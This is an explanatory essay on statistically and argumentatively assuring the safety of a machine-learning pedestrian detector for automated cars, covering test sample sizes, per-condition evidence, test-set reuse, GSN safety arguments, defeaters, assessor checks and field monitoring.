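The team then checks whether 1 − λ exceeds *AC*. This formula weights every tested input equally, so it works only if the tests contain the same mix of conditions as the road. Suppose the system fails in 2% of encounters with a low sun and in 0.02% of all others. If low sun makes up 0.1% of the tests, λ is about 0.022%, and the system passes. On December afternoons, when low sun might make up 3% of encounters, the failure rate would be about 0.079%.

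Dong and colleagues try to estimate P(*i*) instead of assuming it. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate from operating data how often inputs fall into each cell, and weight the cell's error rate by that frequency. In an artificial example with points on a square, the plain average of the cells' error rates is 0.30%, but the weighted average is 0.49%, because inputs are most frequent where the classifier is least reliable. In cells without labelled data, the method treats the network's most frequent answer as the truth, so if the network is wrong throughout such a cell, its errors count as correct answers. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if such regions exist.

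Burton doesn't expect a measured failure rate to be sufficient evidence, and adds a joint condition on the error classes and other properties of the network:

(*E*₁ ≥ *VT*₁ and *OT*₁ ≥ *DC*₁) and … and (*E*ₙ ≥ *VT*ₙ and *OT*ₙ ≥ *DC*ₙ) ⇒ind 1 − λ ≥ *AC*

For each property, *E* is the test result and *VT* is the validation target. *OT* is the share of errors that the operation-time measures catch, and *DC* is the diagnostic coverage those measures need. The label "ind" marks the arrow as inductive in the sense used in logic.

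The inference can fail even if every test result on the left is correct. The targets may be too loose when combined. If three error classes are each allowed in 0.1% of encounters, and 80% of the errors in each class must be caught, each class can leave errors uncaught in 0.02% of encounters. The system can then meet all six targets and still fail in 0.06% of encounters. An error class may also be missing from the list, as people behind umbrellas were at first, or a target may concern a property that is barely related to dangerous failures. Burton therefore wants developers to argue that the measured properties clearly correlate with the failures that remain.

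Coverage is often the least certain number because it has to be estimated from the network's errors, which are few. If the radar catches 18 of 20 staged misses, the estimate is 90%, but the team can claim with 95% confidence only that coverage is at least about 72%. As many as 28% of errors could then go uncaught, rather than 10%.

### How many tests without a failure

The simplest convincing result is a long series of tests without any failure. Suppose the true failure rate is exactly at the limit α. A single independent test then passes with probability 1 − α, and *n* tests all pass with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. The team wants this probability to be at most δ, the risk it accepts of passing a system that is no better than the limit. Taking logarithms of (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ and dividing by ln(1 − α), which is negative, gives:

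*n* ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − α)

| Limit α | Independent tests without a failure, for δ = 5% |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

When the limit α is small and δ is 5%, about 3/α tests are needed if none fails. A limit ten times stricter takes ten times as many tests, whereas reducing δ to 1% takes only about 50% more. If one test fails, the total needed at δ = 5% rises to about 4.7/α. The 5% is the probability that a system exactly at the limit would pass, not the probability that the system is unsafe. A system worse than the limit would pass less often.

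The same reasoning works for distances. If the braking system is allowed to brake for no reason at most once in 2 million km, the developers need about 6 million km without such an event to show that it meets this limit. Betschinske and colleagues note that the usual calculation assumes independent events at a constant rate and, for higher levels of automation, requires distances too long to drive in practice. They reviewed proposed ways to reduce the driving and found that all had substantial gaps and none could fully replace field tests. According to a draft technical specification they quote, a similar amount of driving as for current driver assistance "seems appropriate" for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions. That looks more like a judgment about what is practical than a result of the calculation.

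### Eight failures in 20,000 encounters

The team now replays the camera and radar recordings from its second sample of 20,000 encounters through the complete detection chain, and simulates the effect of slower driving beside parked cars. The car would not have reacted in time in 8 encounters, a rate of 0.04%, which is close to the earlier estimate. The replay counts the remaining failures directly, so it doesn't depend on coverage figures from staged tests.

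To account for chance, the team calculates the 95% upper bound, which is the failure rate at which 8 or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time. This rate is 0.072%, or 14.4 expected failures in 20,000 encounters. The team has therefore not yet shown that the component's failure rate is below 0.05%. To show that with 20,000 encounters, it could have had at most four failures, which would give an upper bound of about 0.046%.

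If the true rate is 0.04%, the team can pass by testing more. With 56 failures in 140,000 encounters, the upper bound would fall just below 0.05%. That is seven times as much data as the team has now, and the team would still pass only about half the time, because the count could easily be higher than 56. For an 80% chance of passing, the team would need roughly 290,000 encounters.

Improving the system may reduce the amount of test data needed, because the closer the true rate is to the limit, the more data the team needs to tell them apart. A system with a true rate of 0.02% would have a 63% chance of passing with a new sample of 20,000 encounters, compared with 10% for the present system.

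All these numbers hold only if the encounters are independent. Ten encounters from one drive share the same weather, camera and often the same streets, so if one fails, others are more likely to fail too. If results from the same drive have a correlation of 0.1, 20,000 encounters from 2,000 drives provide only about as much information as 10,500 independent ones.

### Evidence for each triggering condition

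A sample can be large enough overall but contain almost nothing about a particular condition. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, show this with a network that detects people and other objects in a public collection of driving images. It found 16,101 of 24,650 people, or 65.3%. The total is so large that this figure looks very certain, but the results differ by condition:

| Condition | People detected | Share |
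| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear weather, day | 2,758 of 4,242 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 of 375 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 of 22 | 22.7% |

The method keeps a separate estimate for each condition, with an uncertainty that shrinks as data accumulate. It then averages the estimates, weighting each by how often its condition occurs. For people, the weighted average is the same as the overall figure, but its stated uncertainty is about 21 times as large because it includes the poorly tested conditions.

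Fog at dawn or dusk probably doesn't belong where Herd and colleagues place it, among the conditions where performance appears adequate but needs more testing. If the 22 people in their data for this condition are independent cases, the 95% upper bound on the detection rate is about 42%, so the network is clearly worse there than in clear weather. More images would make the estimate more precise, but the team already has reason to improve the network or exclude fog. The evidence would be weaker if many of the 22 people appeared in the same few images.

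The data contain only one truck on a foggy night, and the network missed it. A simple calculation would give a detection rate of 0%. Using the same method, Herd and colleagues give a more cautious estimate of 33%, but most of that number comes from the neutral starting assumption of 50%. Estimates for rare conditions are also sensitive to wrong weather labels. When the researchers deliberately assigned some clear-day results to fog at dawn or dusk, the estimate for fog rose noticeably, even when they reassigned only a small amount.

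*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* recommends dividing the overall criterion into validation targets for each class of scenario, with required coverage and confidence bounds. The team could allocate a fifth of its 0.05% limit to low sun, which would allow low-sun failures in 0.01% of all encounters. But if low sun occurs in only 0.1% of encounters, the car could fail in one in ten encounters with a backlit pedestrian. Few people would accept that rate, even though the overall average would still be acceptable. Setting a maximum failure rate within each condition prevents this. Burton mentions a similar guarantee, an equal distribution of errors across classes of input.

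If the system's failure rate is below 0.05% in every condition, its average failure rate is below 0.05% for any mix of those conditions. Showing this requires at least 5,990 failure-free encounters per condition. Staged tests can supply many of these for rare conditions such as low sun, if the tests resemble real road encounters closely enough.

### Does a target met in clear weather hold in rain?

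Reusing a result from one condition in another could save a team some of this work. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) tested whether such reuse is justified for detectors that find cars in lidar data. Each detector consists of four separately trained networks, whose outputs provide two indicators of how uncertain a detection is. One rises when the networks disagree about the position and size of the bounding box, and the other when they are less confident that an object is there. The system rejects any detection whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

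The target limits the share of wrong detections among those the system accepts, averaged over frames. The researchers selected a threshold on data from one condition and applied it unchanged to another. They tested transfers from near objects to distant ones, from clear weather to rain, and from the public dataset KITTI to another, nuScenes, as well as the reverse of each. Each dataset had its own detector. For each transfer, they calculated a confidence interval for the share of wrong detections. The target is met in the new condition if the whole interval lies below the limit, and missed if the whole interval lies above it. Otherwise, the result is undecided.

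The main comparison has 240 outcomes, covering different transfers, indicators, limits and random divisions of the data. When Patel and Jung counted every frame as an independent test, 168 outcomes were decisive. At 1%, the strictest limit for which they could select any threshold, one transfer failed in all five divisions of the data. It moved a threshold based on disagreement between boxes from nuScenes to KITTI. At a 10% limit, thresholds moved to far distance or into rain also failed in at least four of the five divisions for at least one indicator.

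But frames from one recording are not independent. A nuScenes recording lasts about 20 seconds, with annotated frames half a second apart, so the same parked car can appear in dozens of them. Patel and Jung therefore repeated the analysis, treating each recording as one unit. Only 5 of the 240 outcomes remained decisive, all of them successes at the 10% limit.

Under the zero-failure bound, selecting a threshold at a limit of 1% requires at least 299 independent units without a wrong detection. Testing it requires 368 because the test uses a stricter error probability of 2.5%. The nuScenes validation data contain 6,019 frames but only 150 recordings, of which 68 were available for selection and 67 for testing. Each of these sets had only 9 to 12 recordings in rain. The data therefore do not show whether the 1% target holds in another condition.

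The frame-based results are still useful as a warning against checking only how well the uncertainty separates correct from wrong detections. In rain, a common measure of this separation rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856, but the average share of wrong detections among the accepted ones rose from 9% to 17%. This was partly because wrong detections were more common in rain, which the separation measure doesn't take into account.

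Some successes were also less impressive than they looked. At the 1% limit, thresholds that still met the target after a transfer accepted at most 29% of the correct detections. A system can always avoid false cars by ignoring most cars, so Patel and Jung call for a second target on missed objects. They link each outcome to a next step:

| Outcome in the new condition | Next step |
| --- | --- |
| Target holds | Use the threshold there if enough real cars still pass it |
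| Target does not hold | Select another threshold, exclude the condition or add a measure elsewhere in the car |
| Undecided | Record more independent sequences and treat the condition as unverified |
| No threshold could be selected | Record more data in the original condition or ask for a different limit |

The study covers one network design and one type of object, and the nuScenes detector found fewer than half of the annotated cars, so the exact percentages may not apply to other detectors. The minimum number of units still applies, and a team can calculate it before sending out any cars. If several conditions must all pass, the team should divide the error probability among them. For ten conditions with a limit of 1% each, this raises the minimum from 299 to 528 recordings per condition.

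### Why repaired failures cannot prove the repair

After retraining on umbrella images, the pedestrian team might rerun the nine recordings that revealed the problem. If the network now detects all nine people, that is weak evidence that the problem is fixed, because the team chose the new images in response to those cases and would have kept changing the network until it passed. A network that had memorised the nine scenes would also pass, but it would miss other people with umbrellas.

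The old failures are still worth keeping because a repeated failure shows that the repair did not work or that a later change undid it.

The problem also occurs when nobody has added the test cases to the training data. Suppose the team produces 20 versions of the system, all with a true failure rate of 0.05%, and accepts any version with at most four failures in 20,000 encounters. Each version has a 2.9% chance of passing. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 45%. The team would release that version with what looks like 95% confidence.

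Repeated testing on the same data becomes less reliable when each result influences the next version. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook on machine learning, describes this as a closed feedback loop between the developer and the test set. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), the possible error after testing *k* versions on *n* examples is of the order of √(log *k* / *n*) if the developers choose the versions independently of the test data. If they use earlier results cleverly, it can reach √(*k*/*n*). For 20 versions and 20,000 examples, these expressions give about 1.2 and 3.2 percentage points, both far too large to show that the component meets a limit of 0.05%.

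In practice, reuse has done less damage than this theory allows. The same paper cites replication studies in which popular benchmarks remained useful after years of reuse, and explains this by the similarity between models. Similar models tend to make the same mistakes, so testing 20 of them gives fewer than 20 independent chances of a lucky score. This is somewhat reassuring for researchers who compare models, but less so for a safety team. A benchmark can rank models correctly even if all their scores are slightly too good, but whether a model meets a safety limit depends on the score itself.

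The safest solution is to use a new test set for every version, but this requires many labelled examples. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives a formula for how many. To measure the error rates of ten versions to within one percentage point, with a 5% risk of being wrong about any of them, a team needs about 300,000 labelled examples in total. It would need only 30,000 if it had fixed all ten versions before seeing any result.

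Another option is to tell the developers less about the test results. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) examines how developers can safely reuse a test set when earlier results influence later choices, and *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) develops procedures for algorithms that change step by step. In the simplest case, an independent group keeps the test set and tells the developers only "pass" or "fail", and the developers stop at the first pass. They then learn only that an attempt failed. If they plan at most five attempts, they can divide the 5% error probability by five. For a limit of 0.05%, each attempt then needs about 9,200 failure-free encounters instead of 5,990, but all five attempts can use the same encounters.

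However, investigators cannot find the cause of a failure from a "fail" result alone. They need the full recordings, which can no longer serve as independent evidence once the team has used them to change the system. A team that wants both to find causes and to show that the system meets the criteria therefore needs separate data for each purpose. It can examine the investigation set as often as it likes but must keep the acceptance set sealed. If a version fails the acceptance test and the team has to know why, it can open the acceptance set, but must then move it to the investigation data and record a replacement.

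The team should separate the sets by drive or, better, by street and day, so that neighbouring frames don't end up in both. If the team stages 200 umbrella scenes in one afternoon with two actors and three umbrellas and puts half in each set, the halves will be too similar for the second to count as new data. With a log of who tested which version on which data and what they learned, an assessor can check how many attempts preceded the successful one.

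Cars on the road can continuously supply new encounters. Herd and colleagues propose collecting data in shadow mode, in which the network runs in a moving car without influencing it. But when the network misses a pedestrian, it produces no detection for anyone to check. The failure appears in the data only if another sensor or a human annotator detects the person, so the team also needs people to search a random sample of recordings in which nothing seemed to happen.

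## Building and judging the safety argument

The pedestrian team now has an FMEA table, a fault tree, a file of investigated failures and a sealed acceptance set. It still has to use them to explain to an assessor why the car is safe enough to release. A safety argument does this with claims and evidence for a stated context. AI has so many uses and changes so quickly that ISO considers it impossible to give detailed requirements for every product. Its specification 8800 therefore concentrates on principles that help each project write its own argument.

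### A short argument for the pedestrian detector

Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard set of boxes and arrows. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its main elements. A claim, which the notation calls a goal, is a statement the team wants to show is true. A strategy explains how the team divides a claim into smaller ones. The context specifies what the words refer to, such as a particular version of the network, and assumptions are statements the team takes for granted. The team keeps dividing claims until it can support each one directly with evidence.

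With 8 failures in 20,000 encounters, the team could not show that the failure rate was below its limit of 0.05%. Suppose it improves the network, and version 9 fails in only 3 of 20,000 new encounters. The 95% upper bound is then 0.039%, and the argument could look like this:

- Claim 1: The car fails to react in time in at most 0.05% of encounters with a pedestrian.
  - Context: network version 9 with the radar cross-check; city streets at up to 50 km/h, by day and night, in dry weather and rain; written definitions of "pedestrian" and "encounter".
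  - Assumption: a separate argument covers cases in which only hardware or ordinary software fails.
  - Strategy: show that the team knows which errors matter and has dealt with them, then measure what remains.
  - Claim 2: The team has identified the relevant errors. Evidence: the FMEA table, and the share of failures in fresh tests that had no row in it.
  - Claim 3: Dangerous combinations of errors are under control. Evidence: the minimal cut sets from the fault tree, with a test of the measure against each one.
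  - Claim 4: The team understands the failures it has observed. Evidence: the investigation of each failure, including the causes that tests refuted.
  - Claim 5: The remaining failure rate is below the limit. Evidence: 3 failures in 20,000 sealed encounters.

The test in claim 5 measures exactly what claim 1 states, but it isn't sufficient by itself, because the 0.039% applies only to encounters like those in the test. If the recordings contained no umbrellas, version 9 could pass and still miss everyone who carries one. The table, the tree and the investigations give the team reason to think that the recordings contain the conditions that matter. They don't show how often the car fails, so claim 1 needs the test as well as these three.

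### Three published structures

Gleirscher and Carlan (2017), in *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases*, criticise arguments that are too abstract to show which result supports which claim, for instance because they cite an entire package of fault trees as a single piece of evidence. Their pattern gives each result its own branch, with one claim for each critical cut set in a fault tree, each high-risk failure mode in an FMEA and each unsafe command in STPA. For each claim, the team shows that it identified, implemented and verified a requirement for a countermeasure.

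Their example is a controller for train doors. In the fault tree for "train departs with open doors", one cut set combines a faulty optical encoder with faulty infrared sensors, and the countermeasure is more robust sensors. The FMEA includes the failure mode "door controller calculates wrong door position". Its countermeasures are the same robust sensors, fault detection in the controller and a wiring check. The fault tree and FMEA branches of the argument both weaken if the new sensors don't work, although they look like separate support for the door's safety.

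Gleirscher and Carlan tried an early version of the pattern with 18 master's students, and four of the six groups could apply it directly to their own analyses. This shows that people with some training can use the pattern, but not that it leads to better arguments. The pattern also leaves out common causes, such as the parked van that affects both camera and radar, and has no branch for failures that nobody predicted.

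In AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring machine learning, Paterson and colleagues follow the network's development through six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has its own argument pattern with blanks for the project team to fill in. AMLAS assumes that the system's engineers have already used hazard analysis to identify the right safety requirements for the component. Failure investigation happens when the team loops back to an earlier stage. After a failed verification test, for example, the team may change the requirements or collect more data.

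A team that uses AMLAS has to be careful with claim 5, because Paterson and colleagues want verification data to over-represent difficult but realistic cases, such as fog combined with a partly hidden sign. The team would therefore have to weight the results, as in importance sampling.

Clause 8 of the ISO specification covers assurance arguments, with subclauses on context, categories of evidence, evaluating the argument, and the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments. Burton and Herd (2023) explain in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* why an argument needs both quantitative and qualitative support. Statistics on the remaining failures are unavoidable for a learned component, but their strength depends on assumptions that no statistic can establish. The pedestrian detector's 0.039% figure, for example, relies on a largely qualitative argument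 that the test encounters resemble the city's traffic.

The pedestrian team could combine the three by taking its overall order from AMLAS and the branches for claims 2 and 3 from Gleirscher and Carlan. It would then have to add claims 4 and 5, and it could check for gaps against the example argument in the annex to specification 8800.

### Recording the reasons for doubt

Someone who writes a safety argument only to convince will leave out its weak points. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report for the British defence laboratory Dstl, recommend including them as defeaters, which are recorded reasons why a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false. For example, if the car misses people in wheelchairs, that rebuts the claim that it detects all pedestrians. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim.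 If the annotators never labelled anyone in a wheelchair, the tests could not have revealed such a miss.

The report contains argument templates for requirements, hazard analysis, safety monitors, learned sensors and later changes to the system. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops with outside experts to find defeaters for these templates. They also suggest writing a counter-case to try to refute the claim. For example, one engineer on the pedestrian team could spend a week arguing that the car will hit someone in its first winter.

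An unexplained failure is a defeater too. Suppose the team has confirmed the causes of two of version 9's three failures. In the third, the car failed to react to a woman in plain view on an overcast morning, yet it reacts correctly in every simulated copy of the scene. This rebuts claim 4, that the team understands the car's failures. It undercuts claim 5 without rebutting it. The failure is already counted among the three, but the team can't tell whether the unknown condition is as rare on the road as it was in the sample. If the cause is the surface of one crossing, for example, the car might fail to react to one person in fifty there.

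Bloomfield and colleagues allow the team to respond to a defeater by finding new evidence, adding a claim, or deciding that the defeater doesn't apply. For the woman at the crossing, the team could drive the same route again at the same time of day. If that reveals nothing, the team would, to be honest, have to narrow claim 4 to "all observed failures except one" and write down why it still considers release acceptable, so that an assessor can challenge the reason.

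Bloomfield and colleagues expect most teams to judge qualitatively whether any significant doubt remains. They regard combining many doubts into one number, a "calculus of confidence", as a research topic.

### How uncertain each part is

Burton and Herd sort the doubts by kind, using a four-level scale from the economist Sheila Dow. The right-hand column applies the scale to the argument for version 9.

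| Level | Source of uncertainty | In the pedestrian argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Chance in the world itself | Nobody can predict when a person will step off the kerb |
| 2 | Limited precision of a measurement | The measured failure rate is 0.015%, but the upper bound is 0.039% |
| 3 | Incomplete evidence | The recordings may lack conditions that occur on the road |
| 4 | Limited knowledge of how things work | The team may not know what makes a person hard for the network to detect |

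Twice as many recordings from the same streets would help at level 2, but very little at levels 3 and 4. Burton and Herd also grade the uncertainty at each level, from certainty through mild and severe uncertainty to ignorance. In a high-confidence argument, only mild uncertainty remains at each of the four levels.

They then examine three things in each part of an argument: whether the context is valid, whether the evidence is sound, and whether the evidence supports the claim. One of their examples is a neural network that recognises pedestrians. Its developers do not fully understand what counts as a pedestrian, which could mean severe uncertainty or even ignorance at level 4. One remedy is to require the car to detect every obstacle, human or not. The developers would no longer have to decide whether someone on an electric scooter is a pedestrian, but the car would probably also stop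 more often for objects such as cardboard boxes.

A monitor for unusual inputs raises all three questions. The developers can't say precisely which inputs are unusual, so the context is unclear. Such inputs are rare, so evidence that the monitor catches them is weak. And if most of the component's misses happen on ordinary images, even a perfect monitor would hardly reduce the failure rate.

Burton and Herd conclude that a convincing safety argument may be possible if either the surroundings or the learned system is well understood. They consider such an argument inconceivable with the methods of 2023 if both are highly uncertain, as seems to be the case for a neural network that detects pedestrians in open city traffic. They advise restricting the operating conditions at first and relaxing the restrictions as evidence accumulates. A team building the pedestrian detector might start with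 a few well-known streets at 30 km/h. Burton and Herd have no measure of how complex a task can be before the argument fails, and they list finding one as future work. Their conclusion therefore justifies caution about open city traffic but does not prove that no safety argument can succeed there.

### When one team does both analyses

Suppose the FMEA table lists partly hidden people as a solved problem, and the acceptance test finds almost no misses among them. If the annotators skipped everyone less than half visible in the acceptance set, as they once did in the training images, the test could not have counted misses of those people. The labelling rule would then make the test agree with the table even if the car still failed to detect them.

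Shared assumptions are a serious objection to counting the inductive and deductive analyses as separate support. Suppose each analysis has a 20% chance of overlooking some dangerous cause. If they are independent, the chance that both overlook it is 4%. Now suppose that half of the 20% comes from an assumption they share. There is then a 10% chance that this assumption makes both analyses overlook the cause. When it doesn't, each still has about an 11% chance of overlooking the cause independently, which adds about one percentage point to the chance that both do. The total is about 11%, so the second analysis adds much less support than it would if the two were independent.

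In partial reply, Gleirscher and Carlan argue that basing a safety argument on an FMEA or a fault tree should reduce confirmation bias, because people doing those analyses look for hazards, while people writing a safety argument tend to look for support. This is a reason to expect the team to list hazards honestly, but it doesn't help with a condition that nobody on the team can imagine.

A better reply is that the analyses work in different directions. The same team that had left umbrellas out of its table found the problem in its tests. Even if one team does both analyses, a disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong or incomplete. Agreement is much weaker evidence. The argument above doesn't rely on agreement, since each analysis supports a different claim, but one bad labelling rule could still undermine claims 2, 4 and 5 together.

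Paterson and colleagues include a separate claim that verification is independent of development. For the pedestrian detector, a second group of engineers would not be enough, because they would have the same blind spot if they used the same labelling guide. The acceptance recordings should come from other streets and seasons, and their annotators should work from the safety requirement instead of the guide for the training images. Someone should also check the assumed frequency of low sun against weather records and repeat important simulator results on a track. If the team can't do all of this, I would start with the labels and frequencies, because the number in claim 5 depends directly on both.

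### What the Chalmers interviews found

In their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) examined how far car developers apply specification 8800. They interviewed 12 people from industry and research about current practice, and another 6 about proposed guidance. Some interviewees knew the specification, but their organisations had no formal process for following it. One reason is that it's voluntary and new, and a company that adopts it now may have to redo the work when ISO changes the requirements.

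Interviewees also described problems with safety standards in general. The standards assume an orderly sequence from requirements to tests, but software teams release small changes continuously. One interviewee considered it senseless to produce a safety case for each of thousands of updates. Another said that programmers fairly often write the software first and the systems group adds the hazard analysis afterwards. Some reported shortcuts, and one said that companies claim to comply with ISO 26262 without doing everything it requires.

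Evidence is also hard to assemble. One interviewee said it is scattered and people collect it by hand for the safety case. Interviewees mostly rated AI tools as very helpful for building the safety argument, but would accept only a medium degree of automation. They wanted a person to remain involved, mainly because an AI tool, unlike a person or company, can't be held accountable. One warned that a hazard analysis written by AI can look convincing but might be "bogus" even if every sentence is "totally fine".

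The interviews covered 18 people, many of whom had no practical experience with the specification. In each round, half or more of the interviewees worked in Sweden. The interviews can't show how common each problem is, but they suggest where an assessor should look, since a hazard analysis that was done late or is fluent but wrong can still look complete on paper.

### A checklist for the assessor

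An assessor rarely has time to repeat the analyses. The checklist below pairs defects in an argument with symptoms that are visible from outside.

| Defect | Symptom |
| --- | --- |
| The claim is too vague to be false | "The detector is sufficiently robust", with no number, conditions or version |
| The evidence is too bulky to check | The claim refers to a 400-page fault tree report, and nobody can name the relevant page |
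| The evidence belongs to another system | The claim is about version 9, but the radar's coverage was measured with version 7 |
| The tested network is not the one in the car | Tests ran on a workstation, but the car uses a compressed copy of the network |
| The team wrote the hazard analysis afterwards | All entries date from the month before release, and none led to a design change |
| Nobody checked a copied or AI-written analysis | The text reads well, but the engineers can't explain how a listed error would reach the brakes |
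| A countermeasure exists only on paper | There is a requirement and a code review, but no test of the combination it should control |
| The step from evidence to claim is missing | Asked why a result supports the claim, the team repeats the result |
| The team has hidden its doubts | The list of defeaters is empty, or someone closed every entry on the same day |
| Unexplained failures have disappeared | The test log contains more failures than the argument accounts for |
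| Two analyses share an assumption | Both cite the same labelling guide or the same estimate of how often low sun occurs |
| Nothing could reopen the argument | The team can't name an observation on the road that would make it withdraw a claim |

The row on the compressed network refers to the version that Paterson and colleagues convert for the vehicle's computer. The conversion stores the network's weights with less precision, which can reduce performance, so they rerun verification on the hardware the car will use.

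A symptom is a reason to ask questions, not proof of a defect. A team may have closed all its defeaters on one day because it held a review that day. The assessor can pick two or three defeaters and ask what evidence the team used to close each one.

### How field evidence reopens the argument

Bloomfield and colleagues divide their top-level claim into two parts, that the system meets its requirements at deployment and that it will continue to meet them. Testing before release cannot settle the second part. Clause 14 of specification 8800 accordingly covers the "continual, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument". It also has subclauses on evaluating risk in the field and on reapproving and redeploying a retrained system.

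An accident is only one of the things that can reopen an argument. Paterson and colleagues report on a decision-support system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose deployment revealed a hazard that the design stages had missed. The system could classify a case correctly but mark too little of the tissue. Its developers had to re-evaluate the original hazard analysis, even though the classification itself was right. For the pedestrian detector, field observations could affect different parts of the argument:

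| Observation | Part of the argument in doubt | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low sun occurs in 3% of December encounters, not the assumed 0.1% | Claim 5 | Recalculate the failure rate with the new mix |
| The car misses a mechanic kneeling beside a van | Claims 2 and 4, and perhaps claim 3 | Investigate, then revise the table and the tree |
| Garages fit replacement windshields with a darker tint | Context | Test the network with images taken through the new glass |
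| The supplier changes the radar's software | Claims 3 and 5 | Measure diagnostic coverage again and repeat the replay |

Only the kneeling mechanic involves a failure. The other three observations show that the car no longer operates in the conditions the team's claims cover. The team would miss them if it counted only collisions.

Paterson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of monitoring. Monitoring during use checks the component against its safety requirements and can switch to a fallback. For example, a car could slow down when its camera and radar disagree too often. Offline monitoring checks whether the requirements themselves are still appropriate, which needs people to compare the fleet's records with the assumptions in the safety argument.

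Before release, the team should set triggers for reopening claims. For example, it could check a random sample of 10,000 encounters from the fleet each month and reopen claim 5 if it finds 10 or more failures. A car exactly at the 0.05% limit would trigger a review in about 3% of months, and would have about a one in three chance of triggering at least one over a year. That seems acceptable in exchange for an early warning.

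Burton and Herd describe two possible outcomes of a review. If the new evidence reduces uncertainty, the developers can relax a restriction, such as by allowing a higher speed, but only after repeating the assurance work for the new conditions. If the evidence contradicts an assumption, they may have to restrict the system or take it out of service until they have an argument that accounts for the evidence. They can impose the restriction before revising the argument, as Waymo did when it paused its freeway rides. To lift the restriction, they would have to repair the affected claims and test the system again on encounters not used in earlier tests.
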